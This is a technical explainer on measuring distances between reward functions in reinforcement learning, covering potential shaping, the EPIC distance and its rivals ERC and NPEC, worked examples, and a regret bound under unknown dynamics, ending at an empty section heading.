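# Distances between Reward Functions and the Prediction of Transfer to New Dynamics

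## Learned rewards and why retraining is an incomplete test

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to every step the agent takes. For a board game, a programmer can write this function in one line, giving 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. Most practical tasks have no such simple rule, so engineers increasingly have a program estimate the reward function from human data. They need a way to check the estimate, because it may be wrong in ways that nobody notices until the agent works under new conditions.

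For about twenty years, the usual way to check a learned reward was to train an agent on it and look at what the agent did. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed comparing the learned reward with a reference reward without training an agent. They believed their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), was the first of its kind. DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) followed in 2022, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) in 2023, and SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance) later. All four build on an older theory of when two different reward functions define the same task.

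### The Markov decision process

The Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent and its surroundings. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward function R, and the dynamics T. The dynamics are the probabilities T(s' | s, a) that the agent lands in state s' after taking action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The reward function R(s, a, s') is the number the agent receives for moving from s to s' by action a. Because the next state is one of its arguments, it can reward two outcomes of the same action differently, and several results in this field depend on this.

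A run through the process is a trajectory, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after a hundred steps adds about 0.37 to the return. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the return stays finite even for a trajectory that never ends.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy, the dynamics and the starting states together determine how likely each trajectory is, and therefore the policy's expected return. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, and a process can have many optimal policies.

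Now write R for the ground-truth reward, the reference that the learned reward should match, and R̂ for the learned reward. Let π* be an optimal policy for R, and let π̂ be the policy that somebody chose because it does well on R̂. The regret is the return lost by following π̂:

regret = G_R(π*) − G_R(π̂)

where G_R(π) is the expected return of π under R. The learned reward picks the policy and has no part in the scoring. Regret also belongs to a particular environment: the same pair of rewards can give zero regret under one set of dynamics and a great deal under another. Hence the difficulty with transfer, the use of a reward in an environment whose dynamics or starting states differ from those in which the reward was learned. In the setting that Gleave and colleagues describe, the developer typically knows the states, the actions and the discount exactly, finds out about T and the starting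 states only by interacting with the environment, and has to infer R from people.

### Sources of learned rewards

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues use push notifications as an example in their conference slides for *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. An app decides whether to send a notification, and users may click on it or reply. A programmer could assign a reward of 1 to a click and 5 to a reply, but would struggle to justify those numbers. The alternative is to estimate the reward from demonstrations, preferences or user-supplied labels.

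Inverse reinforcement learning takes recordings of an expert and searches for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal. Many reward functions meet this condition. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, because every policy is optimal under it. Algorithms therefore need a further rule to choose among or weigh the candidates. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning keeps a probability distribution over them, while the Maximum Entropy variant uses an entropy criterion to select one.

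With preferences, a person looks at two stretches of behaviour, ζ₁ and ζ₂, and picks the better one. The common model of such choices allows for mistakes and makes them likelier when the two returns are close:

P(the person picks ζ₂) = exp(β G(ζ₂)) / [exp(β G(ζ₁)) + exp(β G(ζ₂))]

Here β is a positive number that measures how consistent the person's choices are. At β = 1, a person picks the better of two stretches about 73% of the time if their returns differ by 1, and about 95% of the time if they differ by 3. Training adjusts the learned reward until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones. Learning from labels is simpler, because people assign numbers to the agent's behaviour and the algorithm fits a function to them by regression.

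Even unlimited data of this kind would generally fit a whole set of reward functions equally well, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed for a range of data sources in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. This ambiguity is harmless if every reward in the set leads to the same optimal policy, because a developer can then use any of them and get the right behaviour. Skalse and colleagues showed that this is the case for most sources, as long as the environment stays fixed.

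### Retraining and its two errors

Retraining, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method, is the older way to check a learned reward. An evaluator trains a new policy on the learned reward with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, runs that policy in a test environment and scores the trajectories by the ground-truth reward. When no ground-truth reward is available, people watch the trajectories and judge them. The method is appealing because people ultimately care about how an agent behaves after optimising the reward. In the terms above, retraining estimates regret in one environment.

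Retraining is a slow way to get the estimate. On PointMass, a toy task in which the agent accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the origin, Gleave and colleagues report that training policies for five reward functions, with three random seeds each, took a little over four hours on a workstation. A coarse EPIC computation on the same rewards took 17 seconds. The gap narrows with greater precision, since the full EPIC computation, with 30 seeds and larger samples, took almost two hours. Retraining also has many more settings to get right. The slides by Gleave and colleagues list the algorithm, the number of time steps, the batch size, the learning rate and the entropy coefficient, "and many more".

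A bad setting can produce a false negative, in which the learned reward matches what the user wants but the training algorithm fails to optimise it. The evaluator sees only a low score and blames the reward. For example, if a correct reward is given only at the far end of a long maze, an agent that begins with random moves may never get there, and then it has nothing to learn from. One safeguard is to train another policy on the ground-truth reward, as Gleave and colleagues did in their experiments. If that policy also fails, the algorithm is more likely to be at fault. This safeguard is only partial because two rewards with exactly the same optimal policies can differ greatly in how easily an algorithm learns from them, which is why engineers add hints to rewards.

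False positives are the more serious error for transfer. In a false positive, a bad reward passes the test because it happens to produce the right behaviour in the test environment. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C. The learned reward also ranks A highest, but it ranks C above B. In the test environment the agent goes to A, as it would with the correct reward, so the regret is zero and the learned reward passes. In a new environment where the agent cannot reach A, the correct reward would lead it to B, but the learned reward leads it to C, the state the user likes least.

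Neither longer training nor more test runs would have exposed the mistake. While A is available, a well-trained agent has no reason to visit B or C, so the order in which the reward ranks them does not affect its behavior. Comparing the two reward functions directly does reveal the mistake, provided the comparison includes transitions into B and C.

A false positive can do harm even if no state becomes unreachable. Gleave and colleagues also constructed two rewards, Path and Cliff, for a three-by-three grid. If every move succeeds, the two have the same optimal policy, and retraining could lead an evaluator to declare them equivalent. If only the probabilities in T change, so that the floor is slippery and the agent may slide in the wrong direction, the optimal policies differ. For Cliff, it becomes best to leave the middle row and walk along the top, accepting a penalty of 1 to stay clear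 of a drop with a penalty of 4.

One response is to retrain in a changed environment too. Fu and colleagues did this in 2018, as Gleave and colleagues acknowledge, by scoring learned rewards in a separate transfer environment. This catches an error if the evaluator guessed the right change in advance, and each further guess requires another round of training. Testing the reward on held-out data takes less computation, but Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that accuracy on a test set holds only for the kind of data in the set. Optimising a reward moves the agent to new data, and the agent will tend to end up wherever the learned reward is high, including where it is high by mistake. Skalse and colleagues add that retraining is purely empirical and so provides no basis for theorems.

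Gleave and colleagues concede that every black-box method, including retraining, is predictive only on the transitions that the evaluator visits during testing. A reward distance has the same limit, because somebody has to choose the transitions on which to compare the two rewards. Its advantage over retraining is that this choice doesn't depend on where a trained agent goes.

### Changes to a reward that leave the task alone

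A direct comparison is useful only if it ignores differences that don't affect behaviour. The theory of such differences grew out of reward shaping, the practice of adding bonuses to a reward so that an agent learns faster. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, shows how these bonuses can backfire, using the example of a bicycle that should ride along a row of four positions to a goal. Each ordinary move costs 1, the step into the goal pays 100, and there is no discounting. The designer then adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still costs 1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it rolls forward and back, and its best strategy is to repeat this forever without reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded their agent for driving towards the goal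 and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

The fix is to give each position a potential (0, 3, 6 and 9 in Klassen's example, with 9 for the goal as well) and set the bonus for a move to the new position's potential minus the old one's. Moving forward still adds 3, but moving back now subtracts 3, so a round trip has a total reward of −2, as it did without the bonus.

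In general, let the potential Φ be any bounded function that assigns a number to each state. Potential shaping replaces R by

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. (The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.) The proof that Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, set out takes only a few lines. Add up the shaping terms along the first three steps of a trajectory, each with its discount:

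[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

In the discounted sum of shaping terms, the γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) from the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. As n grows, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero because γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change which policies are best.

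This argument does not depend on the dynamics, because the cancellation happens on each trajectory separately, however probable T makes that trajectory. Two rewards that differ by potential shaping therefore stay equivalent in any new environment with the same states, actions and discount. Jenner and colleagues compare the shaping term to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed to move between two places does not depend on the route.

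The argument needs one adjustment for tasks that end. If an episode stops after n steps, the leftover γⁿΦ(sₙ) depends on the final state, which the agent can influence. Skalse and colleagues (2022) therefore require the potential to be zero at terminal states. Because the values of all policies shift by the same amount, nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, as Klassen notes.

Equivalent rewards can look so different that comparing their tables of numbers cell by cell would hardly reveal that they describe the same task. The slides by Gleave and colleagues describe shaping as "moving reward in time". An extreme case is to let Φ(s) be the best expected return that any policy can achieve from s under R. The best achievable return under the shaped reward is then zero from every state, and the agent is penalized immediately for any wrong move, whereas under the original reward the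 loss might have appeared hundreds of steps later.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the term added to a reward is not potential shaping, the optimal policies will change for some reward function and some dynamics. In the form that Gleave and colleagues cite, the old and new sets of optimal policies have no member in common. Another kind of bonus may still be harmless in a given environment, but none is safe for every reward and all dynamics. The original proof allows any dynamics, including jumps from one corner of a grid to the opposite one. Jenner and colleagues showed that the converse still holds under a weaker assumption: if the agent might move from a state s to either of two next states, there are two different actions that can lead to them. For a developer who knows that nothing in a gridworld teleports but does not know where the walls are, potential shaping is still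 the only additive change that is safe for every reward and every layout.

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant is harmless too, since it multiplies every return by the same constant. So is adding a constant k to every reward, which raises the return of every endless trajectory by k/(1 − γ). This second change is already a case of potential shaping, with Φ equal to k/(γ − 1) in all states. Gleave and colleagues accordingly call two rewards equivalent if positive scaling and potential shaping turn one into the other:

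R_B(s, a, s') = λR_A(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s), with λ > 0

When T is fixed, more changes to the reward preserve the order of policies. One is S'-redistribution, which Skalse and colleagues (2022) introduced. It changes rewards across next states while keeping the expected reward of each state-action pair under T the same. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, one can add 10 to the reward for reaching the first and subtract 10 from the reward for reaching the second. Rewards on transitions that T rules out can take any value. Because the expectation depends on T, the guarantee no longer holds when T changes, which has severe consequences for transfer. Skalse and Abate proved that, within one environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution. Skalse and colleagues build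 *STARC* on this theorem.

### Why plain subtraction fails

*STARC* (Skalse et al.) shows that the L2 distance between two reward functions can be large when they order policies identically and small when they order them in opposite ways. This distance is the square root of the sum of their squared differences over all transitions. Suppose R is 1 on a single transition and 0 on all others. Then R and 100R are 99 apart, although they order all policies identically, and a constant larger than 100 can make the distance as large as one likes. The rewards 0.01R and −0.01R order policies in opposite ways but are only 0.02 apart. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller positive constant brings them as close together as one likes without changing how either orders policies.

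Potential shaping causes the same problem as scaling. An evaluator using L2 distance could penalize a learned reward that differs from the reference only by a large shaping term, and prefer one whose values are close to the reference but that ranks two important outcomes in the wrong order.

The comparison needs a pseudometric, a function d that assigns a non-negative number to each pair of objects and satisfies three conditions: d(x, x) = 0, d(x, y) = d(y, x), and the triangle inequality d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). An ordinary metric must also give any two distinct objects a distance greater than zero. This would be a defect for rewards, because a reward and its double would be some distance apart even though the doubling could not change any agent's behavior. Gleave and colleagues therefore require d(R_A, R_B) = 0 whenever R_A and R_B are equivalent, even if almost all of their values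 differ.

The triangle inequality is also useful when the ground-truth reward R is hard to query, for example because each query takes up a person's time. The builder of a benchmark can construct a stand-in R_P within a small distance ε of R. Then d(R̂, R) ≤ d(R̂, R_P) + ε for every learned reward R̂, which bounds the distance from R̂ to R without further queries to R.

Outside benchmarks, there is seldom a ground-truth reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances among rewards learned by different methods or from different data, and looking for clusters. They argue that a large cluster is more likely to be right because several methods produced nearly the same reward. That is reasonable if the methods err independently, but methods that learned from the same people in the same training environment could easily share a mistake about states that none of the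 data covered.

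## How EPIC computes the distance between two rewards

A reward function has infinitely many equivalents, one for each combination of potential Φ and positive scale, so an evaluator cannot compare two rewards by checking every version of each. Gleave and colleagues instead convert each reward into a standard version that is the same whatever potential has been added, a step called canonicalisation. They then measure the correlation between the two standard versions, which does not depend on the scale of either reward.

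### Canonicalisation

The canonical version of a reward R is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

Lowercase letters stand for the transition under comparison and capital letters for random draws. The evaluator chooses a state distribution D_S and an action distribution D_A, then draws S and S' independently from D_S and A from D_A. E is the average over these draws.

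A shorthand makes the formula easier to read. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s when the action comes from D_A and the next state from D_S, and let m̄ be the average of m over all states drawn from D_S. Then

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γm̄

The part γm(s') − m(s) is potential shaping with m as the potential, and γm̄ is a constant. The canonical reward is therefore equivalent to R and has the same optimal policies under any dynamics. The conference slides by Gleave and colleagues describe it as having a mean reward of zero for leaving any state. This is because, for a fixed s, R(s, a, s') averages to m(s) over the action and next state, and γm(s') averages to γm̄, so the total is m(s) + γm̄ − m(s) − γm̄ = 0.

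Now suppose that somebody has shaped R with a potential Φ, so that the evaluator receives R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) in its place. Each term of the formula picks up some shaping:

| Term | What the shaping adds |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| E[γR(s', A, S')] | γ²E[Φ(S')] − γΦ(s') |
| −E[R(s, A, S')] | Φ(s) − γE[Φ(S')] |
| −E[γR(S, A, S')] | γE[Φ(S)] − γ²E[Φ(S')] |

In the sum of the right-hand column, the γΦ(s'), Φ(s) and γ²E[Φ(S')] terms cancel, leaving only γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S')]. This remainder is zero because S and S' come from the same distribution and so have the same average potential. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) calls it the residual shaping. It is the same for every transition, so it would not affect a correlation even if it were not zero.

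### Why the formula does not contain T

EPIC draws S' independently of s rather than from the dynamics T. Drawing it from T would limit the averages to states that can really follow s or s', but the average potential one step after s would then generally differ from the average potential one step after s'. The terms γ²E[Φ(S')] and γE[Φ(S')] would vary between transitions, and so would the remainder, which would affect the correlation. Drawing S' independently avoids this and lets an evaluator canonicalise a reward without knowing anything about T.

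However, the averages include moves that no action can produce. Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate this with a ten-by-ten grid, which has 100 states and, with four actions, 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state. An agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them, so about 99% of the combinations in the average are impossible.

Gleave and colleagues deliberately include transitions that are impossible in the training environment, because they may become possible under different dynamics or starting states. This is a good reason if the learned reward has sensible values on those transitions. A reward fitted to real trajectories may not, and this objection led to DARD.

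They also calculated how much one bad value can do. If R changes by λ on a single transition from x to x' by action u, the shaping that canonicalisation adds changes by at most

λ(1 + γD_S(x)) D_A(u) D_S(x')

On the ten-by-ten grid, with uniform distributions, four actions and γ = 0.99, an error of 1 on one transition changes this shaping by at most about 0.0025. Gleave and colleagues conclude that D_S and D_A should be broad, so that no single transition has much weight. The bound is less reassuring when many errors have the same sign, because they add up.

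### Pearson distance

With both rewards in canonical form, the evaluator draws transitions from the coverage distribution D and computes the two canonical values on each. Call these values X and Y. Their correlation is

ρ(X, Y) = E[(X − μ_X)(Y − μ_Y)] / (σ_X σ_Y)

where μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation. The Pearson distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), and the EPIC distance between two rewards is the Pearson distance between their canonical versions on D.

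An equivalent way to calculate the Pearson distance is to subtract the mean from each of X and Y, divide each by its standard deviation, and take half the root-mean-square difference between the results. In this form it is an ordinary distance between two standardised quantities, which Gleave and colleagues use to prove that it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. Standardising also removes the effect of scale. Tripling R triples C(R) everywhere, and dividing by the standard deviation undoes the tripling.

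Distances on this scale are larger than the correlations might suggest. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.5. Two uncorrelated rewards are 0.71 apart, and only a perfect negative correlation gives 1. The EPIC distance is undefined for a reward that consists only of shaping, because its canonical version is zero everywhere and correlation with a constant is undefined.

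Although the canonicalisation does not use T, the distance usually depends on T a little through the transitions in D. In most of their experiments on simulated tasks, Gleave and colleagues collected these transitions by running policies in an environment, so the transitions follow that environment's dynamics. Changing D can change the distance between two rewards unless they are equivalent, in which case the distance is always zero.

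### Three states worked through

In the example with states A, B and C, the learned reward wrongly ranks C above B but passes retraining as long as the agent can reach A. To calculate its EPIC distance, suppose each reward depends only on the state the agent enters. Let the true rewards be 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and the learned rewards be 2 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. Let D_S be uniform, and let D give equal weight to all nine pairs of current and next state.

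Both rewards have a mean of 1. Neither depends on where the agent comes from, so the three averages in the formula equal this mean times their coefficients γ, −1 and −γ, and they add up to −1. Canonicalisation therefore subtracts 1 from every reward. The true rewards become 1, 0 and −1, and the learned rewards become 1, −1 and 0. The average product is (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3 and each variance is 2/3, so the correlation is 0.5 and the distance is √((1 − 0.5)/2) = 0.5.

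Next, shape the learned reward with the potential Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 10 and Φ(C) = 20, and let γ = 0.9. Entering B now earns an extra 9 and entering C an extra 18, while leaving them costs 10 and 20. The shaped reward looks nothing like the original:

| | to A | to B | to C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from A | 2 | 9 | 19 | 10 |
| from B | −8 | −1 | 9 | 0 |
| from C | −18 | −11 | −1 | −10 |

The last column is m(s), and the overall mean m̄ is 0. For the move from A to C, the canonical value is 19 + 0.9 × (−10) − 10 = 0. For the move from C to A, it is −18 + 0.9 × 10 + 10 = 1. Across all nine cells, every move to A gets 1, every move to B gets −1 and every move to C gets 0. These are the same canonical values as before the shaping, so the distance to the true reward is still 0.5. Without canonicalisation, correlating the table directly with the true rewards would give a correlation of about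 −0.65 and a distance of 0.91.

The distance of 0.5 does not show which mistake the learned reward contains. A different learned reward that swaps the top two states, giving 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, also has a correlation of 0.5 with the true reward and a distance of 0.5. But an agent that can reach all three states would go to B under this reward and lose return at once, whereas swapping B and C does not reduce return until A is out of reach. The EPIC distance is the same for both mistakes because it is computed without assuming which states the agent will be able to reach.

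The result also depends on the evaluator covering state C. If D and D_S contain only A and B, the true rewards are 2 and 1 and the learned rewards are 2 and 0. Two rewards that rank two states in the same order always correlate perfectly, so the distance falls to zero and the mistake goes unnoticed, as it did in retraining. The choice of coverage distribution is therefore a large subject of its own.

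### Estimating the distance from samples

In a small grid, an evaluator can compute every average exactly. For large or continuous state spaces, Gleave and colleagues estimate the averages from two batches of samples. One batch contains N_V transitions from the coverage distribution D. The other contains N_M pairs (x, u), where x is a state drawn from D_S that serves as the random next state, and u is an action drawn from D_A. In most of their experiments, they derived D_S and D_A from the states and actions in D's transitions.

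For each transition (s, a, s') in the first batch, the evaluator goes through the whole second batch and computes

R(s, a, s') + (γ/N_M) Σ R(s', u, x) − (1/N_M) Σ R(s, u, x)

This leaves out the term with γR(S, A, S'), which is the same for every transition and so does not affect the correlation. The last step correlates the two lists of N_V values. The total computation grows in proportion to N_V × N_M. Nyanhongo and colleagues keep the constant term in their version of the estimator, which adds computation in proportion to N_M².

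Gleave and colleagues normally used 32,768 samples in each batch, which takes 65,536 steps in the environment and, by their count, about 1.07 billion reward queries. EPIC needs little experience of the environment but many evaluations of the reward. This suits a learned reward, which is typically a neural network that a computer can evaluate quickly, but not a reward that exists only as a person's judgement. The slides recommend increasing the number of samples until the confidence interval is small enough for the purpose. Gleave and colleagues obtained these intervals by repeating the estimate with up to 30 random seeds and resampling the results.

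The estimator also assumes that the evaluator can look up the reward of any combination of states and action, which is impossible with only a log of transitions and their rewards. Nyanhongo and colleagues tested the effect of missing transitions with eight states, one action and γ = 0.5. They gave every transition a reward of 1 and added shaping with random potentials of up to 20 in size. The canonical value should always be zero, and it was in all 1,000 simulations with every transition available. With about a third of the transitions missing, the estimates for one transition had a standard deviation of 2.84, and with about 77% missing it was 7.36. The shaping no longer cancels because the sums contain fewer rewards but the estimator still divides them by the full N_M. Gleave and colleagues did not have this problem because all their reward functions were available as programs.

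### Two rival distances

Gleave and colleagues devised two other distances to test EPIC against. Both are natural first ideas.

Episode Return Correlation (ERC) compares two rewards by their returns over whole episodes. The evaluator collects episodes, computes each one's return under both rewards, and takes the Pearson distance between the two lists of returns. Other researchers had already drawn scatter plots of one reward's returns against another's, and ERC reduces such a plot to a number. Comparing returns is reasonable because the agent's goal is to maximise return. If one reward's return always equals a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant, the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

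ERC's weakness is that shaping can change the distance when the starting state is random. Shaping with a potential Φ changes the return of an endless episode by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If every episode starts in the same state, this change is constant and does not affect the correlation. (Episodes that stop after a limited time must also end in the same state.) If the starting state is random, the change differs between episodes, and shaping can move the distance to almost any value. Suppose that episodes start in X or Y with equal probability and that, before shaping, returns from either state have the same mean and a standard deviation of 1. Shaping the reward with a potential of 3 at X, −3 at Y and 0 elsewhere lowers returns from X by 3 and raises returns from Y by 3. The correlation between the original and shaped returns is then only 0.32, so the ERC distance between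 these two equivalent rewards is 0.58.

Shaping can just as easily make unrelated rewards look similar. Two rewards whose returns are uncorrelated are 0.71 apart. If both are shaped with this potential, the starting state accounts for most of the variation in both returns. The correlation then rises to 0.9 and the distance falls to 0.22, although shaping does not change which policies are optimal for either reward.

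Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) finds the reward equivalent to R_A that is closest to R_B. It measures closeness by the difference between the two rewards, raised to a chosen power and averaged over D, as in the L2 distance. The result depends on the scale of R_B. Searching through the equivalents of both rewards would not remove this dependence in a useful way, because multiplying both by tiny constants brings any two rewards as close together as one likes. Gleave and colleagues therefore divide by the distance between R_B and the nearest reward that consists only of shaping. The quotient lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 for equivalent rewards.

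NPEC is still not a pseudometric, since the distance from R_A to R_B may differ from the distance from R_B to R_A. The search is a larger problem in practice. Outside small grids, Gleave and colleagues represent the potential with a neural network and fit it by gradient descent, together with a scale and a constant. They found that the descent converged reliably only if the scale and the constant started close to their best values. A search that stops early overestimates the distance to the nearest equivalent reward. NPEC divides one such estimate by another, so the result can be too high or too low, and the evaluator cannot tell which. EPIC needs no search because its canonicalisation formula gives the standard version of each reward directly.

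### Tests on hand-designed rewards

In 2020, Gleave and colleagues tested the three distances on rewards they had written by hand, so they knew which pairs were equivalent. The simplest test used the three-by-three grid with γ = 0.99. They made D_S and D_A uniform and let D cover every state-action pair once, each with the next state that a successful move produces.

The rewards Sparse and Dense assign different numbers to each transition, but their EPIC distance is 0 because Dense is a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse. Path and Cliff have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds, but they are 0.27 apart, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. Sparse and Cliff are 0.37 apart.

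Path and Cliff should not be at distance zero, because the difference between them matters on a slippery floor. Cliff's penalty of 4 matters only if the agent may slide into the drop. Ignoring discounting and slips elsewhere, an agent that walks beside the drop with probability q of falling loses 4q on average, while the detour along the top loses 1, so the detour is better once q is above one quarter. D contains the moves off the best route whether or not an agent would make them, so the EPIC distance takes their rewards into account even when it is computed on the dry floor. The distance is 0.27 for both floors, although confusing the two rewards does harm only on the slippery one. The distance alone is not an estimate of regret, but Gleave and colleagues proved an upper bound on regret in terms of it.

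NPEC can be computed exactly on a grid this small. Its results were similar to EPIC's, but it separated the rewards less well. Its distances from a reward named Penalty to the others all lay between 0.98 and 1, while EPIC's ranged from 0.66 to 1.

In PointMass, the task is to reach the origin on a line. The states are continuous and the starts are random, so Gleave and colleagues had to estimate all three distances from sampled transitions, which they collected with a policy that accelerates at random. Their sparse reward is 1 within 0.05 of the origin and 0 elsewhere. A dense reward adds shaping based on the distance from the origin, and a third reward is minus that distance. The sparse and dense rewards each came with and without a penalty on squared acceleration, which makes five rewards and two equivalent pairs.

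EPIC put both equivalent pairs less than 0.001 apart. For one pair, NPEC gave 0.58 because its search had not found the right potential, and ERC gave 0.56 because of the random starting states. Two uncorrelated rewards would be 0.71 apart on the Pearson scale, so an evaluator relying on ERC could easily have mistaken the pair for different tasks.

The methods differed as much in the resources they required as in their accuracy. The table below lists the resources used for 25 comparisons among the five rewards, along with the width of the widest 95% confidence interval.

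| Method | Time | Steps in the environment | Widest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, 4,096 samples per batch | 17 seconds | 8,192 | 0.023 |
| EPIC, 32,768 samples per batch | 1 hour 52 minutes | 65,536 | 0.006 |
| ERC | 23 minutes | 6.55 million | 0.016 |
| NPEC | over 8 hours | 75 million | 0.316 |

The paper's main text gives 31 hours for NPEC, while its appendix gives 8, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Both figures are longer than the roughly four hours that retraining needed, which defeats much of the purpose of comparing rewards directly. ERC's narrow interval is no reason to trust its distance, because shaping has distorted that distance and more episodes would only narrow the interval around the distorted value.

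Gleave and colleagues also tested the distances on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with rewards for running forwards or backwards and, for Hopper, for backflips. NPEC did worst. Its estimates often exceeded 1, the theoretical maximum, and its confidence intervals were frequently more than 0.2 wide. ERC did reasonably well because all the rewards had similar shaping.

On Hopper, ERC captured a similarity that EPIC missed. EPIC put every running reward about 0.71 from every backflip reward, as if they were uncorrelated, whereas ERC gave smaller distances when the running and the backflip went in the same direction. This is probably because a forward run and a forward flip earn their rewards at different moments, which weakens the correlation over single transitions, while an episode that moves the robot forwards tends to score well on both. Gleave and colleagues accept that ERC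 may be attractive in some cases, especially because it is so easy to implement. But they advise against using it alone when the rewards may differ by shaping, and an evaluator seldom knows in advance whether a learned reward does.

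## What a small EPIC distance guarantees under unknown dynamics

Equivalent rewards are at EPIC distance zero and have the same optimal policies in every environment. A learned reward is almost never exactly equivalent to the ground truth, so an evaluator needs to know how much return an agent can lose when the distance is small but nonzero. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound on this loss (the regret) in Theorem 4.9, which they call their main theoretical result.

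### The regret bound

Suppose there are finitely many states and actions and γ is below 1. Let π* be optimal for the ground-truth reward R, let π̂ be optimal for the learned reward R̂, and let d be the EPIC distance between the two rewards. Then

G_R(π*) − G_R(π̂) ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ d / (1 − γ)

The factor ‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square reward over the coverage distribution D. It appears because doubling R doubles the regret without changing the EPIC distance. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the discounted length of an infinite episode, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

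K measures how well D covers the transitions that the two policies make. For every transition and time step, K times the probability of the transition under D must be at least the probability that either π* or π̂ makes it at that step. For example, if a policy is certain to make some transition at its fifth step and D gives that transition a probability of 1/100, K must be at least 100. If D leaves out a transition that either policy might make, no K is large enough and the theorem gives no bound.

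The dynamics T do not appear in the distance and affect the right-hand side of the bound only through K, because T helps determine which transitions the policies make. If D is uniform over all combinations of state, action and next state, then K is at most |S|²|A|, the number of combinations, whatever T and the starting states are. An evaluator can therefore compute the distance once, without knowing where the agent will work, and the bound applies to every environment with the same states, actions and discount.

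The bound is symmetric, so it also limits the loss under R̂ from following π*. Gleave and colleagues suggest using this when there is no ground-truth reward. Researchers could examine one learned reward closely with interpretability methods, and some of the assurance would carry over to other learned rewards a small EPIC distance away.

### Where the factor of 16 comes from

The proof first standardises each reward by canonicalising it and dividing the result by its root-mean-square value. Neither operation changes the optimal policies. The EPIC distance d is half the root-mean-square difference between the standardised rewards. Their average absolute difference is therefore at most 2d, because it cannot exceed the root-mean-square difference.

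For each of the two policies, the returns under the two standardised rewards differ by at most e = 2Kd/(1 − γ). The policy makes no transition more than K times as often as D contains it, so the rewards it collects at any step differ by at most 2Kd on average. Summing these differences over all steps, with discounting, gives the bound e.

The regret bound follows from three comparisons. Switching from the standardised R to the standardised R̂ lowers the return of π* by at most e. Under the standardised R̂, π̂ does at least as well as π*. Switching back to the standardised R lowers the return of π̂ by at most e. So under the standardised R, the return of π̂ is at most 2e, or 4Kd/(1 − γ), below that of π*.

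Finally, undoing the standardisation multiplies the loss by the root-mean-square value of the canonical reward. The canonicalisation formula has four terms, each with a root-mean-square value of at most ‖R‖₂, so this factor is at most 4‖R‖₂. Together with the earlier factor of 4, this gives the 16 in the bound.

The first step equates d with half the root-mean-square difference, which requires the canonical rewards to have a mean of zero on D. The mean is certain to be zero if D draws the state, action and next state independently from D_S, D_A and D_S. Gleave and colleagues allow an evaluator to use one distribution for canonicalisation and another for the Pearson distance, but Skalse and colleagues warn in a footnote that this breaks some of EPIC's theoretical results. Most of the published EPIC distances use transitions collected by running a policy, which do not meet the independence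 condition.

A similar bound can be proved by subtracting each canonical reward's mean on D and dividing by its standard deviation there, as the Pearson distance already does. This is a small change to the proof. Subtracting a constant does not change the optimal policies, so the rest of the argument still holds. The regret is then at most 4Kσd/(1 − γ), where σ is the standard deviation of the canonical version of R on D. This bound holds for any D with a finite K, but it no longer contains ‖R‖₂.

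### Continuous spaces

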